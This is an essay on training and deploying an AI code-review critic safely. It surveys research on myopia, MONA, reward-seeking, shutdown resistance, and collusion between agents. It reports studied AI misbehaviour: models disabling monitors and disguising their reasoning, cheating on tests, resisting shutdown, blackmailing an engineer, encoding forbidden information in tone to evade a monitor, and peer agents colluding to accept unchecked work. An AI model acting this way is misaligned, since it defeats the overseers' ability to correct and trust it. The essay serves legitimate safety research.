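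Episodic training could in principle favour the longer horizon. Suppose a critic has come to care about catching untidy code instead of serious faults. If it cares only about the present review, it reports untidy code, scores badly, and training corrects it. If it also cares about untidy code in future reviews, it has a reason to report the refund fault now so that nobody changes the critic. The second critic scores higher in each episode, so a change in the weights that lengthened the first critic's horizon would raise the episodic return. Correcting the aim would also raise it, so the return alone doesn't determine which change training might make, and nobody knows which is easier to make in a large network.

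Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes *myopic training*, which gives an action no credit for what happens beyond a short horizon, from *myopic cognition*, in which the trained system's own decisions ignore what lies beyond it. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Their test case is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for reward later, as in deceptive alignment, so the aim is to build agents that reliably press it.

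### How a short-horizon reward can carry a long-horizon goal

Even a system that maximizes only its immediate reward isn't safe if that reward already includes the value of future outcomes. Hudson's exact construction starts with any goal and defines Q(s, a) as the total reward expected under it, now and later, after taking action a in situation s. It then defines a new goal, with a discount factor of zero, that gives Q(s, a) as immediate reward. The best action is the same under both goals, as long as people and the environment respond to both in the same way. Hudson points out that if the old goal gave the system a reason to prevent changes to itself, the new one rewards it directly for doing so.

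The translation also works in the other direction. For any immediate score M(s, a), we can define a reward R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions available there. A system that maximizes the long-run discounted sum of R will value each action at exactly M(s, a). The discount factor alone therefore doesn't show whether a system will make long plans, since that depends on what the immediate score measures.

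The score for a software critic can be harmless. A program runs the critic's test, which either exposes a bug or doesn't. Suppose instead that an engineer scores each report by how much they expect it to help the team over the coming year. If engineers work better with a critic they trust, a paragraph praising the critic earns points now. The critic then learns to build its reputation, even though its reward ends with the review. The problem is worst when an overseer's forecast is the whole reward for each criticism.

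Hudson's solution adds to the short horizon an option to refuse updates without penalty, so the system has no reason to try to prevent them in other ways. Whether or not it refuses, the system is rewarded for each action according to what that action would have been worth if it had refused. It also gets a small bonus for accepting, so it loses nothing by doing so. Simply rewarding the system for being shut down would work less well because, in Hudson's example of an agent crossing a grid, that reward makes the agent go back and trigger the shutdown on purpose.

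Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that no honest solution could pass, and Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests about 92% of the time, so a system can accept being stopped and still do its job badly. Since the models got the goal from a prompt, the experiment shows that they can follow such a goal when asked, but it doesn't show that they would acquire it through training.

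### Cooperation between copies

A critic that cares only about its own review might still help later ones. In the button example, if the agent in every episode presses the button, each one after the first gets 1 for pressing and loses 10 because of its predecessor, for a total of −9. If none of them presses it, each gets 0. The agents can't bargain across time, but they run on the same weights and probably reason alike. An agent might conclude that if it leaves the button alone, its predecessor almost certainly did too. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls this reasoning superrational, and it can lead an agent with no concern for the future to act as if it cared.

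A critic could treat the notes file in the same way. Leaving a note that defends the reviewer's role lowers a critic's reward by 0.05, and finding such a note raises it by 0.5. If each critic takes its own choice as evidence of what the previous one did, it expects a net gain of 0.45 from writing the note. If it treats the file's contents as already fixed, it expects only to lose 0.05 by writing one. Whether zero continuation value is enough to remove the motive therefore depends on how the critic reasons about its copies.

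Policy-gradient training discourages this cooperation. Given the same inherited file, the critic that writes no note scores 0.05 more, so the update favours not writing. A comment on the essay makes this point and adds that selection among whole models could have the opposite effect, as in the population-based experiments. But if no training episode gave the critic a chance to help its successors, training didn't discourage such help, and it can't do so once the weights are fixed.

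Uncertainty can have a similar effect without any cooperation. Suppose that pressing the button now takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000, and that an agent doesn't know which episode it is in. If it assigns probability p to being one of those later agents, it expects to gain 1 − 10p by pressing. When p exceeds 10%, it does better not to press, even if it cares only about its own reward. A critic that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise act in one setting for the benefit of the other.

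In their essay, Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents that use a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, always defect against copies of themselves, and never wonder which episode they are in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, mostly meets this requirement. But an agent that follows it often has a reason to turn itself into one that cooperates, because it can do better that way. A commenter on the essay doubted that developers could control an AI's beliefs about its situation so precisely, and guessed that doing so would be about as hard as aligning the AI. The task looks easier than that for a critic that has a narrow job and cannot modify itself.

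### Is a short horizon the default?

Two recent papers are more hopeful about what episodic training produces. Mao (2026) argues in *Existential Indifference* that episodic reward removes the main way reinforcement learning creates a preference for self-preservation, because the system gets no reward for ensuring that it will be present later. Hudson considers it "as reasonable" to treat myopia as the default and assume that a model needs some training signal to learn long-term goals, but admits that nobody can be certain what happens inside a neural network.

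Both claims are plausible as far as the reward is concerned, since the update given above doesn't reward surviving into the next episode. But a language model has already been trained on human text before reinforcement learning begins, and that training could have supplied the signal Hudson has in mind. Mao attributes the self-preservation that current models display mostly to patterns in that text. If that is right, episodic reward avoids adding a second source of self-preservation but leaves the main one in place. An aim with no end date may also be simpler to learn than one that ends with the review, just as "find faults" is simpler than "find faults until this report is filed".

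Mao's experiments don't test the claim about episodic reward. Mao scores the language of 600 model outputs for features such as references to the model's own future, and measures how fine-tuning on 500 examples changes those scores. All 300 outputs from three Claude models scored zero for protecting the self and for attachment to goals. These zeros are hard to interpret because a model may have learned to write calmly about its own end and still act to prevent it. Mao calls this possibility "suppressed teleological frustration" and grants that testing for it would require applying measures of shutdown resistance to the same fine-tuned model.

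Mao also proposes rewarding a system for helping its successor and making shutdown easy. Applying this to a critic would need care, because rewarding it for stepping aside could give it an incentive to cause its own shutdown, which would violate a condition of corrigibility.

### Models that aim at the grader

Reinforcement learning may also give a model an aim it didn't start with. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to pursue the approval of whatever scores its work. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model trying to please the grader behaves identically to one trying to do what its developers intend.

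The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then does what it believes the grader prefers, the difference in their behaviour measures how much beliefs about the grader drive the model.

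They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool before it could get the access it needed, but it couldn't finish the job without that tool. At an early stage of training, the copy that believed the grader rewards finished tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. At a late stage the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

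Results were similar for purely stylistic choices. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on things like quotation marks, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The evidence that the tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and the increase was weaker in some evaluations.

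A critic that aims for a high grade will find whatever the grader rewards. That is nearly the same as finding faults if a program reliably verifies each bug, but a critic graded by an engineer in a hurry may learn to write reports that look thorough.

The experiment can't show how far ahead such a model looks. Suppose one critic wants approval only for this review, while another wants approval so that its developers will leave it unchanged. Both will follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. Episodic reward is supposed to produce the first critic, but the second has a stake in staying on. Most of the tasks were also short, so longer plans had little chance to show. In one coding task the model faced a shutdown, and in another it chose training settings for its own replacement, but the researchers scored only the style of the code and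 didn't measure whether the model interfered.

The same method could test whether the critic's motive extends past the current review. The invented documents could state that the grader of the current review rewards detailed reports, while the panel that decides which critic to keep prefers short ones. A second copy of the critic would learn the reverse. If the critic wrote the kind of report the panel prefers, even though this lowered its current reward, that would be evidence that it wants to be kept on. A critic might also follow the panel out of respect for the company's wishes, so the test would need a comparison in which the panel has the same preference but doesn't decide which critic to keep.

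### Tests of shutdown resistance

The best-known evidence that current models resist shutdown comes from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who gave models a series of small problems. Partway through, the models learned that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. By Mao's account, the experiments covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, and the highest rate of resistance was 97%, even with explicit instructions not to interfere.

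Besides its disputed claim about catastrophic cases, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes two weaker claims. The first is that some leading systems now resist shutdown in some situations, and the second is that some future systems will probably do so unless developers intervene substantially. The experiments directly address only the first claim, but even that kind of resistance would make an AI code reviewer hard to manage.

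The experiment doesn't settle the question of horizon, because the models still had problems left to solve when the shutdown came. A model with zero continuation value could still avoid the script in order to finish its present task, just as the models in Biyani and colleagues' tests often put unfinished work first. A more informative test would announce the shutdown after the critic has filed its report and received its score, when resistance couldn't come from a stake in the verdict.

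Mao describes two other experiments that come closer to this. Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in a fictional workplace where they faced imminent shutdown and had found compromising information about the engineer responsible. When the scenario closed off ethical ways of preventing the shutdown, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge whether a newer system should replace an older one, casting the same model sometimes as the older system and sometimes as the newer one. They inferred a bias when a model invented costs of switching as the older system but dismissed equivalent costs as the newer one. An unfinished task can't explain that difference, so the role reversal is better evidence of whether a model has a stake in keeping its post. A company could run this test on its own critic quite cheaply.

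If developers trained these models on separate tasks with a reward at the end of each, as is usual, the results count against the idea that episodic reward is enough to prevent self-preservation. They don't show that the reward caused the self-preservation, because the models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story or following habits learned from human text. Finding the cause would require training two copies of one model, one on the return from single reviews and the other on the total return over many, and giving both the same shutdown test before and after training.

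In all these experiments the model's own operation is at stake. A critic could also protect the planner, for instance by not reporting its faults so that the company doesn't replace it, and here a short horizon should help. Suppose that reporting the refund fault earns the critic 1 point, but that in return for silence the planner could submit an obvious bug next time, which would earn the critic 1.5 points. A critic that expects to benefit from the next review may find this deal attractive. A critic with no continuation value loses a point and gains nothing, unless it reasons about its copies as described above. If the critic protects the planner for some other reason, such as their being the same model, episodic reward still discourages this, but only where the company can discover the fault during training.

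## Rewarding each criticism by an overseer's forecast of its worth

A critic whose reward ends with the review can still plan ahead within it. If a review takes twenty steps, something the critic does at step three can earn it reward at step fifteen, and the engineer may never notice the connection. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon to a single step, using a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training gives the action no credit for anything that happens later.

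### One step of a review

In situation s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i with the highest value of

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ × r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² × r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + …],

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_now(s_i, a_i) + r_approval(s_i, a_i).

Here r_now is the reward an action earns immediately, such as a point for a test that exposes a bug. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

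Suppose the critic has just read the refund change. It can ask what happens when a customer sends the same refund request twice. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that this question will reveal a serious fault worth 1 point, so she gives it an approval score of 0.6. Or the critic can demand that the planner log every refund in an unusual format. She thinks this is harmless but nearly pointless, and gives it 0.1. She doesn't foresee that the planner will get the format wrong in three places, and that the critic can later report each mistake for 0.3 points.

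If the duplicate question actually leads to 0.7 points on average, ordinary training with γ = 1 credits it with 0.7 and the logging demand with 0.9, so the critic learns to create easy faults and then catch them. Under MONA the credits are 0.6 and 0.1. The engineer can score the demand low without detecting the trick, as long as she sees no good reason for it. Her approval of the duplicate question stays at 0.6 whether or not it exposes the fault, although the critic can earn a separate reward for writing the test that proves the bug.

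Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. This should also weaken the motive to finish a review, because an order to stop between steps doesn't take away anything that training would have credited to the last action. But the proof covers only what training rewards, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will think myopically.

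The critic can also still try to fool the engineer within a single step, for instance by inventing an alarming bug. MONA targets only *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post about MONA that single-step hacks are easier to spot and usually less dangerous, because an agent can do less in one step to undermine the evaluation or affect the world. The invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' debates show that such hacks can still spoil a critic's reports.

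### Tests in coding and on a grid

The paper tests MONA in three settings. In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a Python problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the program's score.

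After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on held-out, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

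Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why training with MONA didn't produce them. When Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, about this, Lindner said that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer that marks down the first step of a hack at least slightly.

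Camera Dropbox, a toy problem on a 4×4 grid, allowed longer plans. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. The approval was based on the expected future reward of a policy that pushes in only one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

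MONA also corrected an agent that started out always cheating, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. When the researchers lengthened the horizon, cheating appeared once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second point. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but the horizon at which cheating began hardly changed. Worse forecasts therefore left a narrower safe range. Lindner told Filan that he had expected the errors to do more damage, but he considers random noise fairly benign. Systematic errors worry him more, and an engineer who is always impressed by a certain kind of criticism would make such errors.

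### A loan reviewer that hides its reasons

The loan-review task comes closest to a critic's work, because the model judges somebody else's submission. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and summarized the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the application, seeing only that summary. The researchers didn't want the model to use the applicant's nationality, so a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at it.

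They built the data so that using nationality would raise the score. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time, because under the data's rule every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without nationality and 1 with it.

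Ordinary training took the model well past 0.4 and, according to Farquhar and colleagues, close to a perfect score. MONA reached roughly 0.4. Both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1, so the monitor alone didn't reveal a problem. But when the researchers changed each applicant's nationality and left everything else the same, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

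The ordinarily trained model had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote that a teacher who earned $355 more than she spent had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh. When she was English, it wrote that the same figures left her with very little disposable income and called for careful consideration. A software critic could do something similar if the company told it to ignore which team wrote a change. Its early notes could signal the team's identity by sounding more or less worried, and its verdict could then follow that tone.

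A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide nationality. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still kept nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

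Here the researchers wanted MONA to score lower. It lost 0.6 points of reward, or 30 percentage points of accuracy, all of which would have come from information the model wasn't supposed to use. But nothing in MONA distinguishes a forbidden clue from a legitimate one whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. If the tone had been a real sign of problems in the code, the same training could have lost the same 30 points.

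MONA's rewards did not encourage the model to write useful summaries, since the monitor checked only for nationality. Filan asked why the summaries were still good enough for sound decisions. Lindner replied that each application had only five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the model could repeat them all. He would expect worse decisions if applications were long and summaries had to be short, and in that case he would add approval for including everything relevant. A critic reading thousands of lines of code has to choose what to note, so it would need that approval from the start.

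The team also built an auction game to see whether MONA would stop two agents from colluding. The agents were supposed to compete, but could earn more by taking turns to win at very low prices. They experimented with signals, such as opening at 0.0001 or 0.01 to show how much they could afford. But even under ordinary training, they always went back to competing, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion between a critic and a planner.

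### How the overseer forms the forecast

MONA's safety depends heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct this approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the software review.

| Where the approval comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The engineer predicts how much the criticism would help if she finished the review herself | The critic gets no credit for leads she couldn't follow up |
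| She predicts how much it will help if the critic carries on | The critic gets no credit for leads whose use she can't see |
| A research team or prediction market makes the forecast for her | The forecasters may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the review in a simulation, and the score becomes the approval | The critic can nudge her into completing a hack |
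| The critic finishes the review in a simulation | Most of the incentives of ordinary training return |
| The overseer waits for the real result and passes the credit back | This is ordinary training |

The researchers expect that the second method will often be the right one. They tested something close to the fourth in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy decide, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The model in training got no credit for its own later decisions, so it had nothing to gain by coordinating with itself. It still learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone swayed the frozen copy. Similarly, a company that rewards a criticism when it leads the engineer to reject a faulty change will also reward an alarming tone.

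This restriction rules out less of what makes a software critic easy to train than it first seems to. In a comment under the blog post, one author recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action before judging it, so a critic can run a test and get credit in the same step for the bug it exposes. Archived changes with known bugs should also be safe to use, because the restriction covers only consequences of the critic's own actions. The engineer can use the archive to check whether a criticism points toward the real fault. She shouldn't score it by how often reviews containing such a criticism turned out well, because that would indirectly pass the outcome back to the critic.

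Forecasts can also mislead when nobody observes the outcome. Filan pointed out that an overseer who misses a hack entirely won't reward its first step, and one who understands it will disapprove. The method fails when an overseer foresees the payoff but not the bad way the agent will get it. Lindner accepted that a prediction market could fail this way, because some traders would bet on the high score without caring how it came about. He thought a human overseer was more likely to either miss the hack entirely or understand it, and couldn't think of a plausible case where someone predicts the future well but doesn't see that the path is bad.

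An engineer might reward a critic's self-praise because she forecasts that it will help her team. Her forecast can be right, but her approval still gives the critic a stake in keeping its post. The company can reduce this risk by asking her only how much the criticism will help find faults in the change under review.

### Approval learned from examples

No company can pay an engineer to judge every step of millions of training reviews, so a model would have to learn the engineer's judgements. Heath made a first attempt at this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action leads to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it leads to cheating. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. He also tried exact, noisy and deliberately wrong approval, with horizons of one and four steps.

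None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent cheating. The best of them never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. This learned-approval run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent failing at almost everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating may only mean that the agent had learned very little. With longer training, it might become competent or start to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once.

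He did not retrain the agents, so his 91.5% and 0% figures confirm only that the released data contain the original contrast. The experiment that would matter most for critics also remains to be done. It would use approval learned from real reviewers and run long enough for the critic to find the approval model's weaknesses.

### Leads that the overseer can't see the point of

MONA's drawback for a critic is that training reinforces a line of questioning only if the overseer can foresee its value. Suppose each question carries a 0.1-point penalty for the time it takes. Asking which time zone the refund server uses reveals a serious fault, worth 1 point, in 30% of reviews, so the question is worth 0.2 points on average after the penalty. If the engineer can't see what time zones have to do with refunds and puts the chance of finding a fault at 5%, the critic's net reward is −0.05, and training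 makes it ask the question less often.

Long before any engineer notices the pattern, a critic might learn from thousands of reviews that such questions help it find faults. If the earlier critic needs these questions to catch six of the 30 faults it finds, missing all six would cut its checking power from 75% to 60%, with false alarms unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought the dangers it guards against were still limited.

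Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks they may be too pessimistic. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Other strange moves by Go programs begin to make sense about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. An overseer with some time to look ahead might therefore approve many moves she would never have thought of. Lindner agreed that a group of experts debating the move might have approved it. He compared this to supervising research, where he often recognizes that a student's proposal is excellent even though he couldn't have come up with it.

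This has some support. The paper proves that if the approval equals the reward the overseer would expect from finishing the task herself, and training finds the best action in every situation, the agent will do at least as well as she would by that measure. When a reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer could simply choose the actions herself, the authors replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. In the loan task, the monitor was the same model as the untrained agent, so the agent became better than its monitor, although the known right answers also helped train its decisions.

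Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a good amateur's judgements and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. A company could run a similar test on its critic by using junior engineers as overseers and counting the planted faults that the critic finds and the engineers miss.

The loss is probably smaller for a critic than for a planner. A planner's move can succeed without anyone understanding it, but a critic eventually has to explain the fault to the engineer, so the loss is mainly in the steps leading up to the report. The critic can also explain those steps. Its question about time zones no longer looks pointless once it says that the duplicate check compares dates and that two requests can arrive on either side of midnight. But a critic could also learn to make useless questions sound worthwhile. The paper allows an agent to explain itself before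 the overseer judges, though it warns that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

Longer steps would help too. Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible without letting the model cause serious harm, or set up something people can't undo, before anyone checks it. The critic could then ask ten questions to follow a hunch, and the engineer would judge only what it found. A critic that can only read code and run tests on an isolated copy can do little damage, so it can probably have longer steps than a planner. But if the whole review becomes one step, the reward for the final verdict again reinforces the critic's early notes, which is how the loan reviewer learned to hide its reasons. The company could let the critic investigate freely within one step and still judge its notes separately from its verdict.

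## Fixed terms, memory wipes and replacement of critics

Episodic rewards and MONA shape a critic during training. Once the company deploys the critic, its weights may stay fixed, but it can still learn from what it remembers of earlier reviews. A fixed term of, say, 20 reviews limits how long this can go on. It should lower the critic's continuation value, because a critic that has to leave after its twentieth review gains little from protecting its role. It should also remove bad habits the critic has picked up on the job. The experiments so far provide much more evidence about habits than about continuation value.

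### What ends when a term ends

When a human official's term ends, they leave and take their memories with them, but with an AI critic, the company can end four things separately.

| What the company ends | How | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | It closes the running session and opens a new one | Notes, weights, the planner's memory |
| The memory | It deletes the critic's notes and history | Weights, project files, the planner's memory |
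| The weights | It has a different model do the reviews | Any notes the new model receives, the planner's memory |
| The seat | It abolishes the role or gives the access rights to someone else | Whatever the critic wrote into code and files |

Replacing a critic's weights may leave much of the critic in place. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose developers keep it consistent entirely through text. At every call, their software inserts a statement of Ada's identity and retrieves relevant memories of earlier sessions. The design doesn't depend on a particular model. A company that ran its critic this way could swap the model and still have the same critic, with the same notes about its past successes.

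A replacement can also pick up its predecessor's habits from the record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted, they generally continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

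Deleting the notes may not be enough either. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that goals induced by prompting still reached and influenced later sessions through ordinary files in 11% of runs without a memory tool. A company can also retire a model without destroying it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 under a commitment to preserve its models' weights, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. A company that keeps an old critic's weights can bring it back if the replacement is worse.

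### Deals that depend on the next review

A known end date should undo collusion that rests on future favours. Take the earlier deal in which reporting a fault earns the critic 1 point, while silence gets it a favour worth 1.5 points in the next review. Silence is the better choice only if the chance of a next review is above two thirds. In the last review of a fixed term that chance is zero, so the critic reports the fault. The planner has no reason to return a favour in the last review, so silence in the review before it gains the critic nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier review. The company could also end terms at random. If each review has a one-in-three chance of being the last, terms average three reviews and the critic can expect 1 point from either silence or reporting.

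Some models behave roughly this way when they set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-R1 compete as sellers and used the prompt to set how far ahead each should maximize profit. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 10% above it with one patient and one short-sighted seller, and at about the competitive level with two short-sighted sellers. If this carries over to reviewing, shortening only the critic's horizon would weaken its deals with the planner without ending them.

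Announcing the end of a term is less reliable. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini model moved to unconditional defection and OpenAI's to unconditional cooperation as the chance of a repeated game ending after each round rose to 75%. *Coopshift* (2026) compares telling a model that this is the final round with telling it that another is 99% likely. Which message led to more cooperation depended on the game and the stage of the model's training. A company therefore can't assume that a critic will review more honestly once it knows it is about to leave.

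### The peer-verification game

Collusion can also develop from past reviews, without any promise about the next one. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember them all. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as checking a Python function against its specification. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work, so each is both a planner and a critic.

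Under the rule, an agent may accept only on the basis of its peer's complete log, a record of every tool call. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the game, explains why the agents cannot share a complete log. They have five rounds of messages with a limit of 200 characters each, about 1,000 characters in all, while the logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters. The rule therefore allows the agents only to reject.

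The feedback pushes the other way. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and every match earns both of them 10 points. Each then writes a private reflection that stays in its memory. Let p be the chance that the peer's work is correct. For an agent that hasn't seen the log, its own verdict earns on average

10p for accepting and 10(1 − p) for rejecting.

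Accepting yields more reward whenever p is above one half. Luo and colleagues' base model solved 87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance was worth 8.7 points and obeying the rule 1.3. As in the solver-auditor game, better work gives the critic less reason to check. But the agents are told to maximize reward *while complying* with the rule, so an agent that accepts is disobeying its instructions.

Shi and colleagues found that agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Luo and colleagues rescored the published runs on ten of the fifty task sequences. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten models but still colluded in 82% of episodes, so using a more capable critic does not prevent collusion here.

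Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work. In others, one agent first relaxed the rule against accepting work without the raw log in its private reflections. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a similar reflection before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after a reflection of this kind, and 11.4% of the time after any other reflection.

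Shi and colleagues also found that agents colluded less when they could remember less of their history. This is the closest the original study comes to a term limit, and it suggests that the habit of colluding depends on memory. But it doesn't show whether a company can break that habit once it has formed.

### Changing one thing after collusion has formed

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs of agents play episodes with rewards until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the history. Each pair continued from that history several times, with one thing changed each time. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models, with only code tasks and two rounds of messages instead of five. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

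| Change after collusion has formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None: the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
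| Reward stops, one memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one memory wiped | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Pairs that never received a reward didn't collude in ten episodes. The reward therefore started the collusion, but the collusion continued after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent noted in its reasoning that the reward was "no longer paid", but accepted anyway. Pairs that had made an explicit agreement also kept to it. These agents had just read that no later payment would come, so they weren't holding out for one.

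Cahyono tested whether the models simply repeat whatever they did last. He cut each history before the first episode in which both agents accepted, when most verdicts had been rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. The agents stopped rejecting as soon as the rule allowed it, although they kept accepting when the reward for it stopped.

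The habit was weaker in a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, in which the agents answered questions by searching a database. They still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they knew it had stopped. How long a bad habit lasts may therefore depend on what the critic reviews, and the code results alone could overstate the problem.

### Replacing one agent or both

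In most of Cahyono's tests, replacing an agent means wiping its memory while keeping the same weights, name and seat. With the reward stopped, wiping one agent's memory ended collusion in every pair, but only because collusion requires both agents to accept unverified work. The agent that kept its memory went on accepting it (in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini), while the wiped agent never did. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new made no difference.

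This means the software company has to replace a critic that has stopped checking, because replacing the planner won't make it start checking again. A critic with a wiped memory follows the rule at first, but if the company keeps giving it the same feedback, it learns the same lesson as its predecessor.

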